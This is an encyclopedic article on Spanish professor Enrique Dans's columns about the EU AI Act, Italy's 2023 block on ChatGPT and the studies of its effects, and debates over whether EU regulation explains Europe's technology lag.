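# Enrique Dans on the EU AI Act and the regulation of artificial intelligence

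## Who Enrique Dans is and what the AI Act requires

Enrique Dans is a Spanish professor of innovation at IE University in Madrid, a daily technology blogger and a newspaper columnist. Since 2023 he has argued in his column that the European Union regulates digital technology, including artificial intelligence, more readily than it builds or adopts that technology. The EU's general law on artificial intelligence is the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Dans does not argue against all regulation. In April 2023 he called it absurd to expect technology to regulate itself, and in the same passage he warned against politicians who regulate "by ear" and think first of restrictions.

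### Dans and his outlets

Dans has taught information systems at IE since 1990 and became a full professor there in 2000, according to IE's faculty profile, *Enrique Dans*. He has a doctorate in management from the University of California, Los Angeles. In part of his dissertation, he measured what small and medium-sized firms gain from adopting information technology, and he often returns to firms of that size in his writing on regulation. He is also a senior fellow in the technology policy programme of the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a think tank, according to its page *Enrique Dans*.

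Dans has published his blog, enriquedans.com, every day since February 2003, with an English version on the publishing site Medium. He also writes a weekly column for Invertia, the business section of the online newspaper El Español. In August 2025 he reported more than ten thousand visits a day to the blog, about 71,000 readers on Medium and 253,000 followers on X. The page where he gives these figures also lists his seat on the board of El Español from 2015 to 2020 and his role as a "Key Opinion Leader" for Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker. He praised Huawei for its patents in a 2024 column.

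### How the Act sorts AI systems

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without needing a national law. It places duties mainly on two groups, which the Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* calls providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in the course of its work. For example, a company that sells software for ranking job applicants is a provider, and the employer that buys it is a deployer.

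Each of them has obligations that depend on what the system is for. The Act bans a few practices outright, including social scoring, in which an authority or company rates people on their behaviour or character and then treats them badly in an unrelated setting, or more harshly than their behaviour warrants.

High-risk systems, which include software that ranks job applicants, are the tier below the banned uses. The provider of such a system must manage the risks it poses, check the quality of the data used to train it, write technical documentation and design it so that a person can oversee it. Because the provider must do all this before selling the system, Dans and others call the approach preventive regulation, as opposed to liability after harm has occurred. The provider must also assess whether the system conforms to the rules. Providers of hiring software do this themselves, but the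 Act requires an outside certifier for some other products, such as many medical devices that contain AI.

Transparency duties cover systems that might mislead people about what they are dealing with. A company that runs a chatbot must make sure users know they are talking to a machine, unless this is obvious. According to the consultancy PwC's (2021) summary of the original proposal, this rule is meant to let people decide whether to continue. The final text also requires synthetic images, audio, video and text to be marked, and Spain proposed its own fines in this area in 2025.

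All other AI systems are classed as minimal risk, and the Act adds almost no requirements for them. The usual examples are spam filters and video games that use AI. PwC noted in 2021 that the vast majority of AI systems belong in this class. The Act's heaviest duties do not apply to AI in general, although many people on both sides of the public debate argue as if they did.

### The chapter on general-purpose models

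Sorting by purpose works for a product with a specific purpose but works badly for a model such as those behind ChatGPT, which can both write poems and rank job applicants. The developer may not know what its customers will do with the model. A customer who builds a hiring tool on it knows the use, but did not choose the training data and often cannot inspect it. The 2021 proposal would have put most of the burden on that customer.

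Legislators were aware of the gap before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, nineteen months after the proposal. The Council, which represents the national governments, had been working on a short set of provisions for general-purpose systems and adopted them in its position of December 2022. ChatGPT made the question urgent, and the Parliament went further. In *Too many rules or zero rules for the ChatGPT?*, De Minico (2023) dates the Parliament's amendments to 11 May 2023 and says they replaced the provider's sole responsibility with a chain of accountability. De Minico also criticised the law of the time for swinging between no rules for ChatGPT in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and too many in the AI proposal.

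The final Act has a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Every provider has to document its model, give information to the firms that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Further duties apply only to models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 operations. ICA Oviedo, the bar association of the Spanish city, listed these further duties as negotiators agreed them in December 2023: evaluating the model, assessing and reducing systemic risks, testing it adversarially, reporting serious incidents to the Commission, securing it against attack and reporting on its energy efficiency.

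There is disagreement about whether this was the right fix. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, see it as a move from reactive to proactive governance, which may ease the old worry that regulators always act too late. They also question how well authorities can enforce the rules and whether the rules will stay relevant. Dans raised the second concern a year later about Spain's labelling bill, arguing that when a government tries to get ahead of a technology with strict rules, those rules risk becoming outdated.

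### From proposal to application

The Act took a little over six years from first policy paper to law. Pérez-Llorca (2024), a Spanish law firm, traces it to a Commission communication of 25 April 2018, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, and a coordinated plan that December. The Commission presented its proposal on 21 April 2021. The Council adopted its position in December 2022 and the Parliament in June 2023, and the two reached a political agreement on 9 December 2023 (Radel-Cormann, 2024, *EU Institutions reached agreement on AI Act*). The Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May. The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July and entered into force twenty days later.

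No one had to comply with the Act as soon as it entered into force, because its duties were set to apply in stages over several years. Telefónica's *The European Artificial Intelligence Regulation* lists most of the original stages, and Article 113 of the Act gives the one for 2027.

| Original date | What was to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The bans |
| August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
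| August 2026 | Most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as hiring |
| August 2027 | High-risk rules for AI in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts and toys |
| 2030 | Last provisions, for a few specific cases |

The table shows the plan adopted in 2024. A 2026 amending law, known as the AI omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules. *La IA entra en una fase crítica en Europa* (Montañez Romero, 2026) describes a phased rollout that runs to 2028.

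### What Dans wrote, and when

The earliest known text of his argument dates from 12 April 2023, two years after the Commission's proposal. Nothing he wrote about the proposal when it was published has been found, nor anything about the political agreement of December 2023. He may well have written about them, since he posted on his blog every day in 2021 and 2023.

At least nine of his Invertia columns from April 2023 to October 2025 bear on the subject. Two, both from the autumn of 2025, name the AI Act. In a third, he attacks the draft without naming it. The other six concern European technology policy more broadly, and the rules he criticizes in them include data protection, competition law and the approval of driver-assistance software in cars. This matters for testing his case, because a law other than the AI Act may be the reason a product is missing from the European market.

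The first column, Dans's *La compleja regulación de la tecnología* (2023) ("The complex regulation of technology"), responded to Italy's block on ChatGPT, which was based on data protection law. It mentioned only in passing that Europe had been considering how to regulate such models for some time.

Five weeks later, on 17 May 2023, Dans discussed the draft Act in *El futuro ecosistema de la IA* ("The future ecosystem of AI") (Dans, 2023). He feared that a few companies controlling the most widely used algorithms could distort people's picture of the world, as he thought the large social networks had done. He considered open-source software, which anyone may inspect and modify, one of the best protections against this. He wrote that the European proposal would oblige anyone who put an algorithm on the market to license it and certify it against every possible risk. He argued that volunteer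 communities could not meet such a duty, so the clause would all but rule out open-source generative AI and leave the field to the corporations. He hoped someone in the EU would have the common sense to amend the draft.

This is wrong as a description of the 2021 proposal. The Commission's text left most AI systems alone and required conformity assessment only for high-risk ones, which providers could often carry out themselves. But the column appeared six days after the Parliament's amendments, which came close to what worried him. They placed duties on providers of "foundation models", then the term for large general-purpose models, and explicitly included models released under open-source licences. Dans does not say which version he had read, but if it was the Parliament's, he exaggerated a real problem.

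The final Act adopted much of the amendment he wanted. A provider that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters public, does not have to draw up technical documentation or inform the firms that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and models with systemic risk get no exemption. This was the most specific objection to the Act that Dans published in these years, and the one that the legislators' later changes came closest to meeting.

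Dans published *La IA y el cortoplacismo* (2023) ("AI and short-termism") on 18 October, while the Council and the Parliament were negotiating the AI Act. It discussed a survey by a research centre at his own university in which 68% of Europeans wanted governments to limit AI to protect jobs. Dans argued that firms forbidden to replace workers with algorithms would lose to American and Chinese competitors and eventually close, so the jobs would be lost anyway. No such ban was being considered for the AI Act. He was criticising public opinion and the politicians who might follow it with the next election in mind.

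The columns from 2024, the year the Act was adopted, do not discuss it. On 27 March, two weeks after the Parliament's vote, Dans published *Regula, que algo queda…* (2024) ("Regulate, and some of it will stick"), whose title plays on a proverb about slander. It compares the strategies of the United States, China and the EU, and the European law it discusses is the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on very large platforms. Dans published *Estados Unidos inventa, China copia… y Europa regula* (2024) ("The United States invents, China copies… and Europe regulates") on 26 June, after the Council had approved the AI Act but before it appeared in the Official Journal. Its examples are Tesla's driving software and the AI features that Apple was withholding from European phones.

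In the angriest of the columns, *Querida UE, no me protejas tanto* (24 December 2024), Dans asked the EU to protect him a little less and complained that many AI models were unavailable in Europe because their makers feared enormous fines. He did not say which law the fines would come under. None of the AI Act's duties applied yet, so the makers could not already have breached it, but a company planning a launch could reasonably have taken its future duties into account.

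Dans first names the Act on 17 September 2025, in *Multas millonarias por deepfakes* (2025) ("Million-euro fines for deepfakes"), a column on Spain's proposal to punish unlabelled AI content. He describes it briefly and correctly as a law that classifies uses by risk and is stricter with the more dangerous ones. The tone changed a fortnight later in *Europa también puede crear inteligencia artificial* (2025) ("Europe can create artificial intelligence too"), which does not mention the Act and presents companies such as the French model developer Mistral and the German image-generation firm Black Forest Labs as evidence against the idea that Europe only regulates. Dans mentions the Act again on 15 October, alongside the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, in *Europa quiere aplicar la inteligencia artificial, no solo regularla* (2025) ("Europe wants to apply artificial intelligence,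 not only regulate it"). There he welcomes Apply AI, a billion-euro Commission programme to speed up adoption, and says that regulation should be "a platform, not a wall".

Dans has kept writing on both themes since. In the headline of a February 2026 post, filed under his blog's *regulation* tag, he called on Europe to ban the advertising model of social networks, a far more drastic measure than anything the AI Act imposes on spam filters or chatbots. In June he called a pause in AI development a good idea that will never happen. In July, in *La oportunidad de Europa en inteligencia artificial no está donde todos están mirando* (2026), he suggested that Europe may be misleading itself by asking how it can compete without controlling the largest models.

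## Italy's block on ChatGPT and the question of what to regulate

When Dans published his column on 12 April 2023, ChatGPT had been unavailable in Italy for twelve days. Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had ordered OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded on 31 March by blocking Italian internet addresses. Dans called Italy the first country to ban access to ChatGPT. An article from Bocconi University more precisely calls it the first western country, since people in China and Russia, among others, already had no access.

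### The block and the fine

The Garante acted after a fault on 20 March let some ChatGPT users see other people's chats and personal information over about nine hours (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*). The AI Act was still a proposal, so the Garante relied on the GDPR, which requires companies to have a legal basis for any use of personal data.

Besides the fault, the Garante questioned whether OpenAI had any legal justification for collecting personal data on a massive scale to train its algorithms, according to the Macau Daily Times. It also objected that ChatGPT could produce false information about real people and that OpenAI had no system for checking users' ages. OpenAI faced a possible fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide sales.

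The two sides settled the matter within a month. The Garante's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), an order issued the day before Dans's column appeared, required OpenAI to offer users in Italy an easy way to object to the use of their data for training, ask every user's age at first access, and submit a plan for proper age verification by the end of May. OpenAI reopened the service on 28 April, and the Garante announced that the changes gave more rights to people across Europe, including those who did not use ChatGPT.

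The Garante continued its investigation and announced a €15 million fine in December 2024. It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without an adequate legal basis and had not told people enough about it, ABC News reported in *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*.

In March 2026 the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the city's court of first instance, annulled the fine because the wrong authority had imposed it. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with a single establishment in the EU answers to the authority of that country for its cross-border use of data. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023. The Irish authority formally recognised it as OpenAI's EU establishment on 15 February 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened its penalty proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before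 that date. The judge held that the Garante had been entitled to open the case but should then have passed it to the Irish authority. That reasoning leaves open whether OpenAI broke the law when it trained ChatGPT.

The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". The Garante ordered the block ten days after the security failure, but three years later no penalty was in place. If European regulation failed here, it failed on coordination and speed, which was not Dans's complaint.

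### From fear of technology to lost competitiveness

In the April column, Dans argues that the people who write the rules are seldom experts and more often politicians. They start regulating when they notice a technology's dangers, because living beings fear any change, and they give much less thought to the dangers of adopting it slowly. So the rules err on the side of restriction. Too much restriction prevents adoption, and a country that adopts a technology late becomes less competitive.

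Dans argues that people who cannot use algorithms will lose their jobs to people who can, and that a generation of Italians without easy access to tools like ChatGPT will do worse at work than their foreign peers. He also argues that firms barred from using language models will be less competitive than foreign firms that can use them, and will disappear in what he calls our Darwinian capitalist system. He returned to society's initial fear of technology in a January 2025 column on schools, *Inteligencia artificial y educación*.

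The first step of Dans's argument does not fit Italy well. A specialist authority ordered the block, and one of the country's most prominent politicians sided with Dans. Matteo Salvini, then deputy prime minister, said he hoped firms could use ChatGPT again soon because otherwise Italy would "have a gap compared to all other European countries". Dans has a better case on expertise. The Garante planned to hire AI specialists after the block, according to the Reuters report by Pollina and Mukherjee, *Italy watchdog to review other AI systems after ChatGPT brief ban*, which suggests it felt it needed them.

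A larger difficulty is that the prediction requires the restriction to last. The Garante had issued a temporary order with conditions, most of which OpenAI could meet by changing its website. Dans treated the block as a decision about whether Italians would have the technology at all. Aloisi and De Stefano (2023), writing in *Generative AI needs more than a light touch* while the block was in force, saw it as a precautionary measure against a company whose exciting product did not entitle it to a "regulatory free pass". The outcome fits their reading better. Dans could still answer that a firm that has lost a tool overnight will hesitate to build on the next one, and some of the stock market evidence below suggests this.

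In his column of 18 October 2023, on the survey in which 68% of Europeans wanted limits on AI to protect jobs, Dans shifted part of the blame from politicians to voters. He attributed the result to people's time horizons. A worker who hopes to retire before the company fails has good reason to want protection now, and a politician focused on the next election, at most four years away, will provide it even knowing that it is short-sighted. He compared AI to the spreadsheet, which let accountants who could use it replace those who could not, rather than replacing accountants itself.

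This is a more convincing account of over-regulation than the one about ignorance, because it holds even if every regulator is an expert. But Dans reached his conclusion from the survey by treating a wish for limits as a wish for a law forbidding firms to replace workers with algorithms. A government can limit job losses in other ways, such as by making firms consult their staff or pay for retraining, and these would cost a firm much less than a ban. The survey figure alone does not show which kind of limit people had in mind.

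### What the block did to developers and firms

The block came without warning, applied only to Italy, and was later lifted. Economists could therefore compare how Italians' work changed with how work changed over the same days in similar countries, a method called difference-in-differences.

The first result appeared to confirm Dans's fears. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked more than 8,000 users of GitHub, the largest site for storing and sharing code, in Italy, Austria and France. Their paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, dated 20 April 2023, reported that the output of Italian software developers fell by about 50% in the first two business days after the block and then recovered.

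The 50% figure refers only to "releases", finished versions of a program that the developer publishes for others to download. On an average day, about 2.4% of the users who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. These users' total activity did not measurably change, and the block had no detectable effect on users who listed no organisation.

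The same two economists replaced the paper in June 2024 with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, and the result changed. They now had more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison, and looked at four working days on either side of the block. Across all Italian users, they found no significant effect on the quantity or quality of output. However, the chance that a user closed an "issue" (a bug report or request on a project) on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, against an average of 1.4%.

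Less experienced users, those who opened their accounts in 2017 or later, produced more. They were about 10% more likely to record any output in the first two working days after the block, and project owners accepted a larger share of the changes they proposed. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with faults they could not recognise, though they allow that it may only have distracted them.

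In *Beyond Code*, Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) reached a conclusion closer to Dans's. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four during it and four after. They measured productivity by counting new projects, saved changes to code and proposals to merge changes. By this measure, productivity in Italy fell by 6.4% during the block and then returned to its earlier level. Developers' use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%, although that estimate is less certain. Beginners lost the most productivity, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky had found.

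The choice of comparison countries and the way each team counted output probably matter more than the length of the study. Bonabi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to length, arguing that four days are too few to see the effect on work that goes through cycles of design, testing and feedback. That is doubtful because the largest weekly drop they estimate, 7.9%, came in the first week of the block, which includes the days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect.

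The two teams also disagree about what else Italians could use. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues date Bard's arrival in Europe to July 2023 and Claude's to May 2024, and Bertomeu and colleagues give the same month for Bard. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, stayed available. Italians could also still use common ways round the block, such as virtual private networks, which hide a user's location. Google searches for these networks jumped in Italy within days.

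The main evidence of how the block affected firms comes from share prices. Bertomeu and colleagues compared listed Italian companies with European companies of similar size and profitability in the same industries. During the block, shares in Italian firms whose work ChatGPT could more readily do or assist performed about 9% worse than shares in less exposed ones, and the effect was larger for small and new firms. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly. One explanation the researchers offer is that the block protected large established companies from smaller challengers.

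The exposed firms' share prices did not noticeably recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, perhaps because investors expected more trouble with regulators. This finding comes closest to Dans's medium-term prediction. It does not appear in the abstract of the version published in the *Journal of Accounting and Economics* in August 2025, *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, which focuses on financial analysts. Analysts working in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts during the block than foreign analysts covering the same firms, and forecasts became less accurate.

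The studies make it likely that some Italians already depended on ChatGPT by the spring of 2023 and that losing it suddenly did them some harm, probably reducing programmers' output by a few per cent. They don't show whether a country that restricts AI for years loses its firms, because four weeks is too short for a company to lose its customers to a foreign rival or for anyone's education to suffer much. The estimates may also overstate the effect of a longer restriction, since some of the loss came from rearranging work at a day's notice, which a firm does only once. Or they may understate it, since people who got round the block made the loss look smaller than it was, and losing a better chatbot than the ChatGPT of early 2023 would presumably do more harm.

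None of the studies estimates the value of what the Garante obtained in exchange, such as the right to keep one's data out of training, and Dans's column leaves this out too. He equates the harm of restriction with the harm of slow adoption and doesn't weigh any benefits against it.

### Uses, technologies and models

People who share Dans's worry about restriction often say that the law should regulate the uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. He does not appear to have said this outright in any column, but several passages support the inference that he agrees. In April 2023 he described language models as old machine learning with much more computing power, and said the novelty lay in uses that much of society could not yet imagine. In May 2023 he objected to certifying every algorithm before release. In September 2025 he noted without complaint that the AI Act classifies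 uses by risk, and criticized only Spain's wish to go further. However, his April 2026 column *Cae mal la inteligencia artificial* ("People dislike artificial intelligence") calls for society to regulate AI, supervise it and subject it to explicit social goals, without distinguishing the technology from its uses.

EU law has its own version of this idea, called technology neutrality. Ojanen's *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* defines it as the principle that legislation should focus on effects or functions and should not favour or discriminate against any particular technology. Such a law is meant to keep working after the technology changes. Open Forum's *Understanding Europe’s approach to AI*, an account from the Act's designers, also describes the Act as a law about the uses of AI. The Act imposes duties when a bank screens mortgage applicants with AI, but not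 when a phone unlocks by recognising its owner's face.

The Italian block shows that technology-neutral rules can have severe effects. The GDPR covers personal data whatever technology a company uses to process them. It has no chapter on AI, yet the Garante used it to block ChatGPT throughout Italy.

The Act is only partly technology-neutral. Its duties for general-purpose models apply regardless of how customers use the models, and the threshold for the strictest duties is based on the computing power used to train a model.

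The case for such rules is that some problems arise before anyone uses the model. The Garante's main complaint was that OpenAI had no legal basis for the personal data in its training material. A rule for banks or employers cannot address that. *LLMs meet the AI Act* (Pagallo, 2025) also focuses on developers, whose models bring risks of discrimination, malicious use and environmental harm. It is also cheaper for one developer to correct a fault than for thousands of customers to work around it.

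The argument against this approach is that it makes developers address risks that may never arise. The developer of a model that people use only to summarise meetings has the same basic duties as the developer of one that ranks job applicants. Rules tied to a technical feature also become outdated quickly. If developers learn to train equally capable models with less computing, a threshold based on computing will not cover them, so the Act allows the Commission to change the figure.

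Patrick Grady, of the think tank ITIF, made the related objection that the draft Act defined AI so broadly that it penalised technologies which posed no new risks. He wanted it to cover only the specific approaches that did. This would have made the law less neutral towards technology, since legislators would have had to name the technologies that worried them and keep the list up to date.

Judging by the Italian case, a law that covered only the uses of AI would leave a real gap, because training a model is not a use. That gap justifies some duties for model developers. How heavy those duties should be remains an open question, and Dans's concern about small developers and volunteers is still relevant to it.

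### The bans Dans wants

Dans does not oppose strict rules as such. In an interview published by the Spanish edition of Business Insider on 5 February 2026, he said that social networks should be banned for the whole population. The Spanish government had just announced that it would ban them for under-16s. Six days later, in *¿Podría España prohibir redes sociales?* (2026), he asked whether Spain could ban the networks whose business model is to spy on citizens, and insisted that the question was not rhetorical.

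When Dans called that month for Europe to ban the networks' advertising model, he gave fraud as a further reason, citing a Juniper Research estimate that social networks had shown Europeans scam advertisements 993 billion times in 2025. By April he was criticising the plan for minors as political theatre. The title *Prohibir a los menores o prohibir el negocio que vive de engancharlos* (2026) presents a choice between banning minors and banning the business that lives off hooking them.

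These positions mostly fit the preference for regulating uses, since a network could give up tracking and keep its software and users. The positions fit less well with the argument of April 2023. Many small European firms find customers through targeted advertising, and if only Europe banned it, they would lose a tool that competitors elsewhere still had. Dans could reply that surveillance adds little to an economy while generative AI adds a lot. But the case against a ban would then depend on the size of the benefit rather than on the mere fact of restriction.

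In April 2023, Dans dismissed "impossible moratoria" on AI development, certain that nobody would comply and that they would only reward those who ignored them. In June 2026, the AI developer Anthropic urged a global pause, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*. That month, Dans still expected that a pause would never happen, but he now called it a good idea.

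## The United States, China and Europe compared as the Act was adopted

In a March 2024 column comparing Europe with the United States and China, Dans gave his fullest explanation of why Europe trails in technology. He was discussing the Digital Markets Act (DMA), under which the European Commission had just opened its first investigations, but his argument applies to any law that tries to prevent harm in advance, including the AI Act.

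### The comparison of March 2024

In Dans's account, the United States encourages innovation regardless of the consequences, and its legislators tend to deal with a problem only after it has occurred. He thinks this approach allows harm, and writes that if Facebook had started in Europe, it might well never have become a tool for manipulating elections or inciting genocide, though it would not have grown so large either. Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, likewise contrasts EU law, which restricts companies before any harm appears, with American regulators, who tend to wait for evidence of it.

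China competed for years on cheap labour and now competes on engineering and automation. Dans writes that a large share of the world's industrial robots are there, and that the government runs the country like a gigantic corporation. The government also learned to use the size of its market to decide which foreign companies may enter and what they may sell, and it can require some of their managers or part of their capital to be Chinese.

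According to Dans, Europe has few innovators partly because its legal system puts consumer protection first, and a system that tries to anticipate every possible harm is not friendly to people who try new things. Languages, national laws and cultures also divide its market. Lacking innovators, the EU turned to legislation. It has 448 million inhabitants with more money to spend than people in most other markets, so it can tell foreign companies to accept its rules or stay out. Dans finds this relatively similar to what China did.

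China and the EU both use access to their markets as leverage, but the EU does not use it to build European companies. China's conditions for entry gave Chinese managers and investors a share in foreign companies' business, and keeping other foreign companies out left room for local ones. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) requires gatekeepers to change how they treat users and smaller rivals, but not to take on European owners or managers. This difference supports Dans's conclusion better than the similarity does.

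Dans does not blame the EU for trying to regulate everything, because it is trying to protect people's rights better and other countries have often copied its rules in whole or in part. But he very much fears that Europe cannot become a leader through regulation, and he expects it not to lead in anything in particular unless it becomes a better place to innovate.

Dans is less clear about cause and effect. He says that preventive law holds innovators back, and also that the EU turned to legislation because it had so few innovators. Both can be true if the shortage led to rules that made it worse, but then the digital laws did not cause the shortage in the first place.

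### Europe as a secondary market

By June 2024 Dans worried more about what Europeans could buy than about what they could build. He wrote that the old saying about America inventing and China copying was nearly out of date, since China was now at the forefront of fields from energy to AI, and that American limits on chip exports had only given China a reason to catch up sooner. Only Europe had not changed, and it still tried to make regulation its competitive advantage. In his view it gained little from this except fines from the companies whose products Europeans liked most.

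Dans conceded that the strategy had worked reasonably well so far. Companies complained but paid, because the market was large and rich. He now feared that they would start treating Europe as a secondary market, launching new products elsewhere first and selling Europeans older versions until the new ones had proved successful.

One of his two examples was Tesla's driving software, which European rules restricted although he considered it "infinitely safer" than a human driver. He cited no study for this. The other was Apple, which was about to withhold its new AI features from European iPhones, citing the DMA. The features reached those phones in spring 2025, about five months after the American launch. This fits his prediction, though a delay of months is a much smaller loss than a product that never arrives. Companies also have an interest in blaming the regulator for a delay, because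 annoyed customers put pressure on Brussels.

Dans opened his Christmas Eve column that year by calling himself a convinced pro-European. He credited EU membership with bringing Spain investment, a stable currency and more modern laws. He then complained that the EU had drifted towards regulating "absolutely everything", and that Europeans who wanted certain products had to lie or cheat to get them.

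Dans makes his most careful causal claim in this column, that too much regulation can easily smother a technology in its early stages. This claim leaves room for strict rules later. He also makes his boldest, that anyone can prove the effect by comparing how much "ultra-regulated" Europe has innovated in recent decades with how much the United States or China has. But comparing three economies proves very little about one cause, because they differ in so many other ways, several of which Dans had listed himself in March.

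### Whether the lag or the law came first

Many powerful people share Dans's view. In February 2025 the American vice-president, JD Vance, told an international summit that the EU was "late to the race" in AI because of its digital regulation, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025). The best-known academic reply is *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024) by Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. Bradford accepts that Europe is far behind but denies that strict digital law is the main reason.

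Bradford bases much of her case on timing. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, and she argues that Europe barely regulated the digital economy before 2010. Its e-commerce directive of 2000 shielded platforms from liability for what users posted, much as American law did. The only other notable digital law was the Data Protection Directive of 1995, which was weaker than the GDPR. Europe produced no company comparable to Google in those years, even though its rules were fairly permissive.

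Economic data also show that the lag began well before the GDPR applied in 2018. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, wrote *The future of European competitiveness* (2024) at the Commission's request. He found that output per hour worked in the EU rose from 22% of the American level in 1945 to 95% in 1995, then fell below 80%. He attributes the reversal mainly to Europe's failure to exploit the internet, both in founding technology companies and in spreading the technology through the rest of the economy. Excluding the technology sector, productivity grew about as fast in Europe as in the United States over the past twenty years.

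In 2003 Europe accounted for 22% of the world's spending on high-tech research and development and the United States for 55%, according to Bruegel's *Deregulating artificial intelligence will not boost EU tech markets* (2026). By 2013 the shares were 18% and 53%. European companies had put their research money into established industries such as cars, a choice that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act can have influenced.

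Bradford herself reports a good reply to the argument that Europe's lag predates the GDPR: it does not predate all preventive regulation. The legal scholars Anupam Chander and Tal Zarsky hold that even the older European rules did damage. Chander credits Silicon Valley's success partly to weak privacy law in the United States. Zarsky writes that if the whole world had lived under the 1995 directive, there might have been no Facebook, Gmail or Amazon.

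In June 2024 Dans traced Europe's protective approach to Roman law and the Napoleonic codes, which put the citizen's rights ahead of business. But continental Europe had the same legal tradition during the fifty years in which it was catching up with the United States. For the tradition to explain why Europe then fell behind, it would have to do more harm in digital markets than in older ones. That is plausible, since the first company to grow large online often keeps the market, and a year's delay matters more there than in making cars. Dans does not make this argument in the columns.

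Bradford's second, weaker argument is that EU digital law has mostly affected large American companies, and few people think those companies stopped innovating. But Google can afford a cost that would put a start-up out of business. She acknowledges this when discussing the GDPR, citing a 2022 study that found numerous apps left Google's app store after the law took effect. She adds that some of those apps were probably copies of others, so their loss need not have meant less innovation.

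### Scale, money and people

Bradford's article gives four causes of Europe's lag other than digital law, and her later summary for the website ProMarket adds a fifth. She puts the lack of a single digital market first. Bradford notes that Amazon began by selling books in English to a whole continent of English readers, which no European bookseller could have done. In her article, she also describes legal barriers, citing a 2019 survey in which more than 60% of European businesses called differing national procedures for value-added tax a significant obstacle.

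Her other causes are shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws, the lack of an immigration policy designed to attract talent, and rigid labour markets. On immigration, she cites a study which found that 55% of America's billion-dollar start-ups have an immigrant founder. Dans also names the first two of her five causes. He wrote about fragmentation and languages in March 2024 and about scarce venture capital in October 2025, but he has never said how much of the lag he attributes to each.

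From 2013 to 2024, private investors put $471 billion into AI in the United States, $119 billion in China and about $50 billion in the EU, according to Bruegel. There is some disagreement about the stage at which European start-ups run short of funding. Bradford says they can often raise their first money but struggle in later rounds. *European Competitiveness, and How Not to Fix It* uses figures from Draghi's report to put the gap with the United States at around 80% at every stage, which would mean early money is scarce too.

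These causes also reinforce one another. Draghi argues that fragmented markets drive fast-growing companies abroad, which leaves European investors with fewer projects to finance and keeps the capital markets small. Almost 30% of the "unicorns" (start-ups that came to be worth over a billion dollars) founded in Europe between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad. Strict digital law could contribute too. If investors expect it to make a start-up less profitable, its effect will appear in the figures as a shortage of capital.

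Draghi is often cited in support of Dans's view, with some reason. He writes that "inconsistent and restrictive regulations" hinder innovative companies at every stage of growth, and that more than half of small and medium-sized European firms name regulation and paperwork as their greatest challenge. He also counts around 100 laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, in a passage that the Irish technology entrepreneur Patrick Collison quotes in *Draghi on Europe*. In September 2025, Draghi said the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for EU firms relative to American ones, and he called the AI Act "another source of uncertainty", Euronews (2025) reported.

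On AI, though, Draghi is closer to Bradford. According to heise online's *Draghi competition report*, he attributes American strength mainly to the size of Amazon's, Microsoft's and Google's cloud businesses, their partnerships with developers such as OpenAI, and the supply of venture capital. He praises the aims of the GDPR and the AI Act but objects to their complexity and overlaps. ECIPE, a think tank that favours open markets, goes further in *Why GDPR Reform Isn’t Enough*, arguing that fixing either law would matter less than removing the barriers between national markets, especially in services.

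This dispute is partly about what counts as regulation. Bradford defends one kind of law by blaming bankruptcy law, labour law and 27 sets of tax procedures, which are all regulation too. Much of her evidence therefore supports Dans's complaint that the EU regulates "absolutely everything". But most of the rules she blames are national, and the usual remedy for 27 differing national laws is a single European one. The Commission made this case for the AI Act, arguing that a different AI law in each member state would have cost companies more.

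China is the hardest case for Dans's "easy proof", because he groups it with the United States as a place that innovates more than ultra-regulated Europe, yet China also has strict rules. Bruegel writes that Chinese developers must train chatbots only on government-approved information and follow very strict content rules and tight limits on sending data abroad. The government also keeps issuing new decrees in response to problems such as deepfakes, so companies cannot be sure what the rules will be next year. Bruegel nonetheless put China's best models only two months behind America's in March 2026.

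Chinese history fits the careful version of Dans's claim much better. Bradford observes that until recently the Chinese government let its technology companies grow largely unhindered. Jack Ma, a founder of the online retailer Alibaba, has credited the company's success to the lack of early internet regulation. China imposed strict rules once its companies were large. The EU did what Dans had warned against and adopted the AI Act while most European AI companies were still small.

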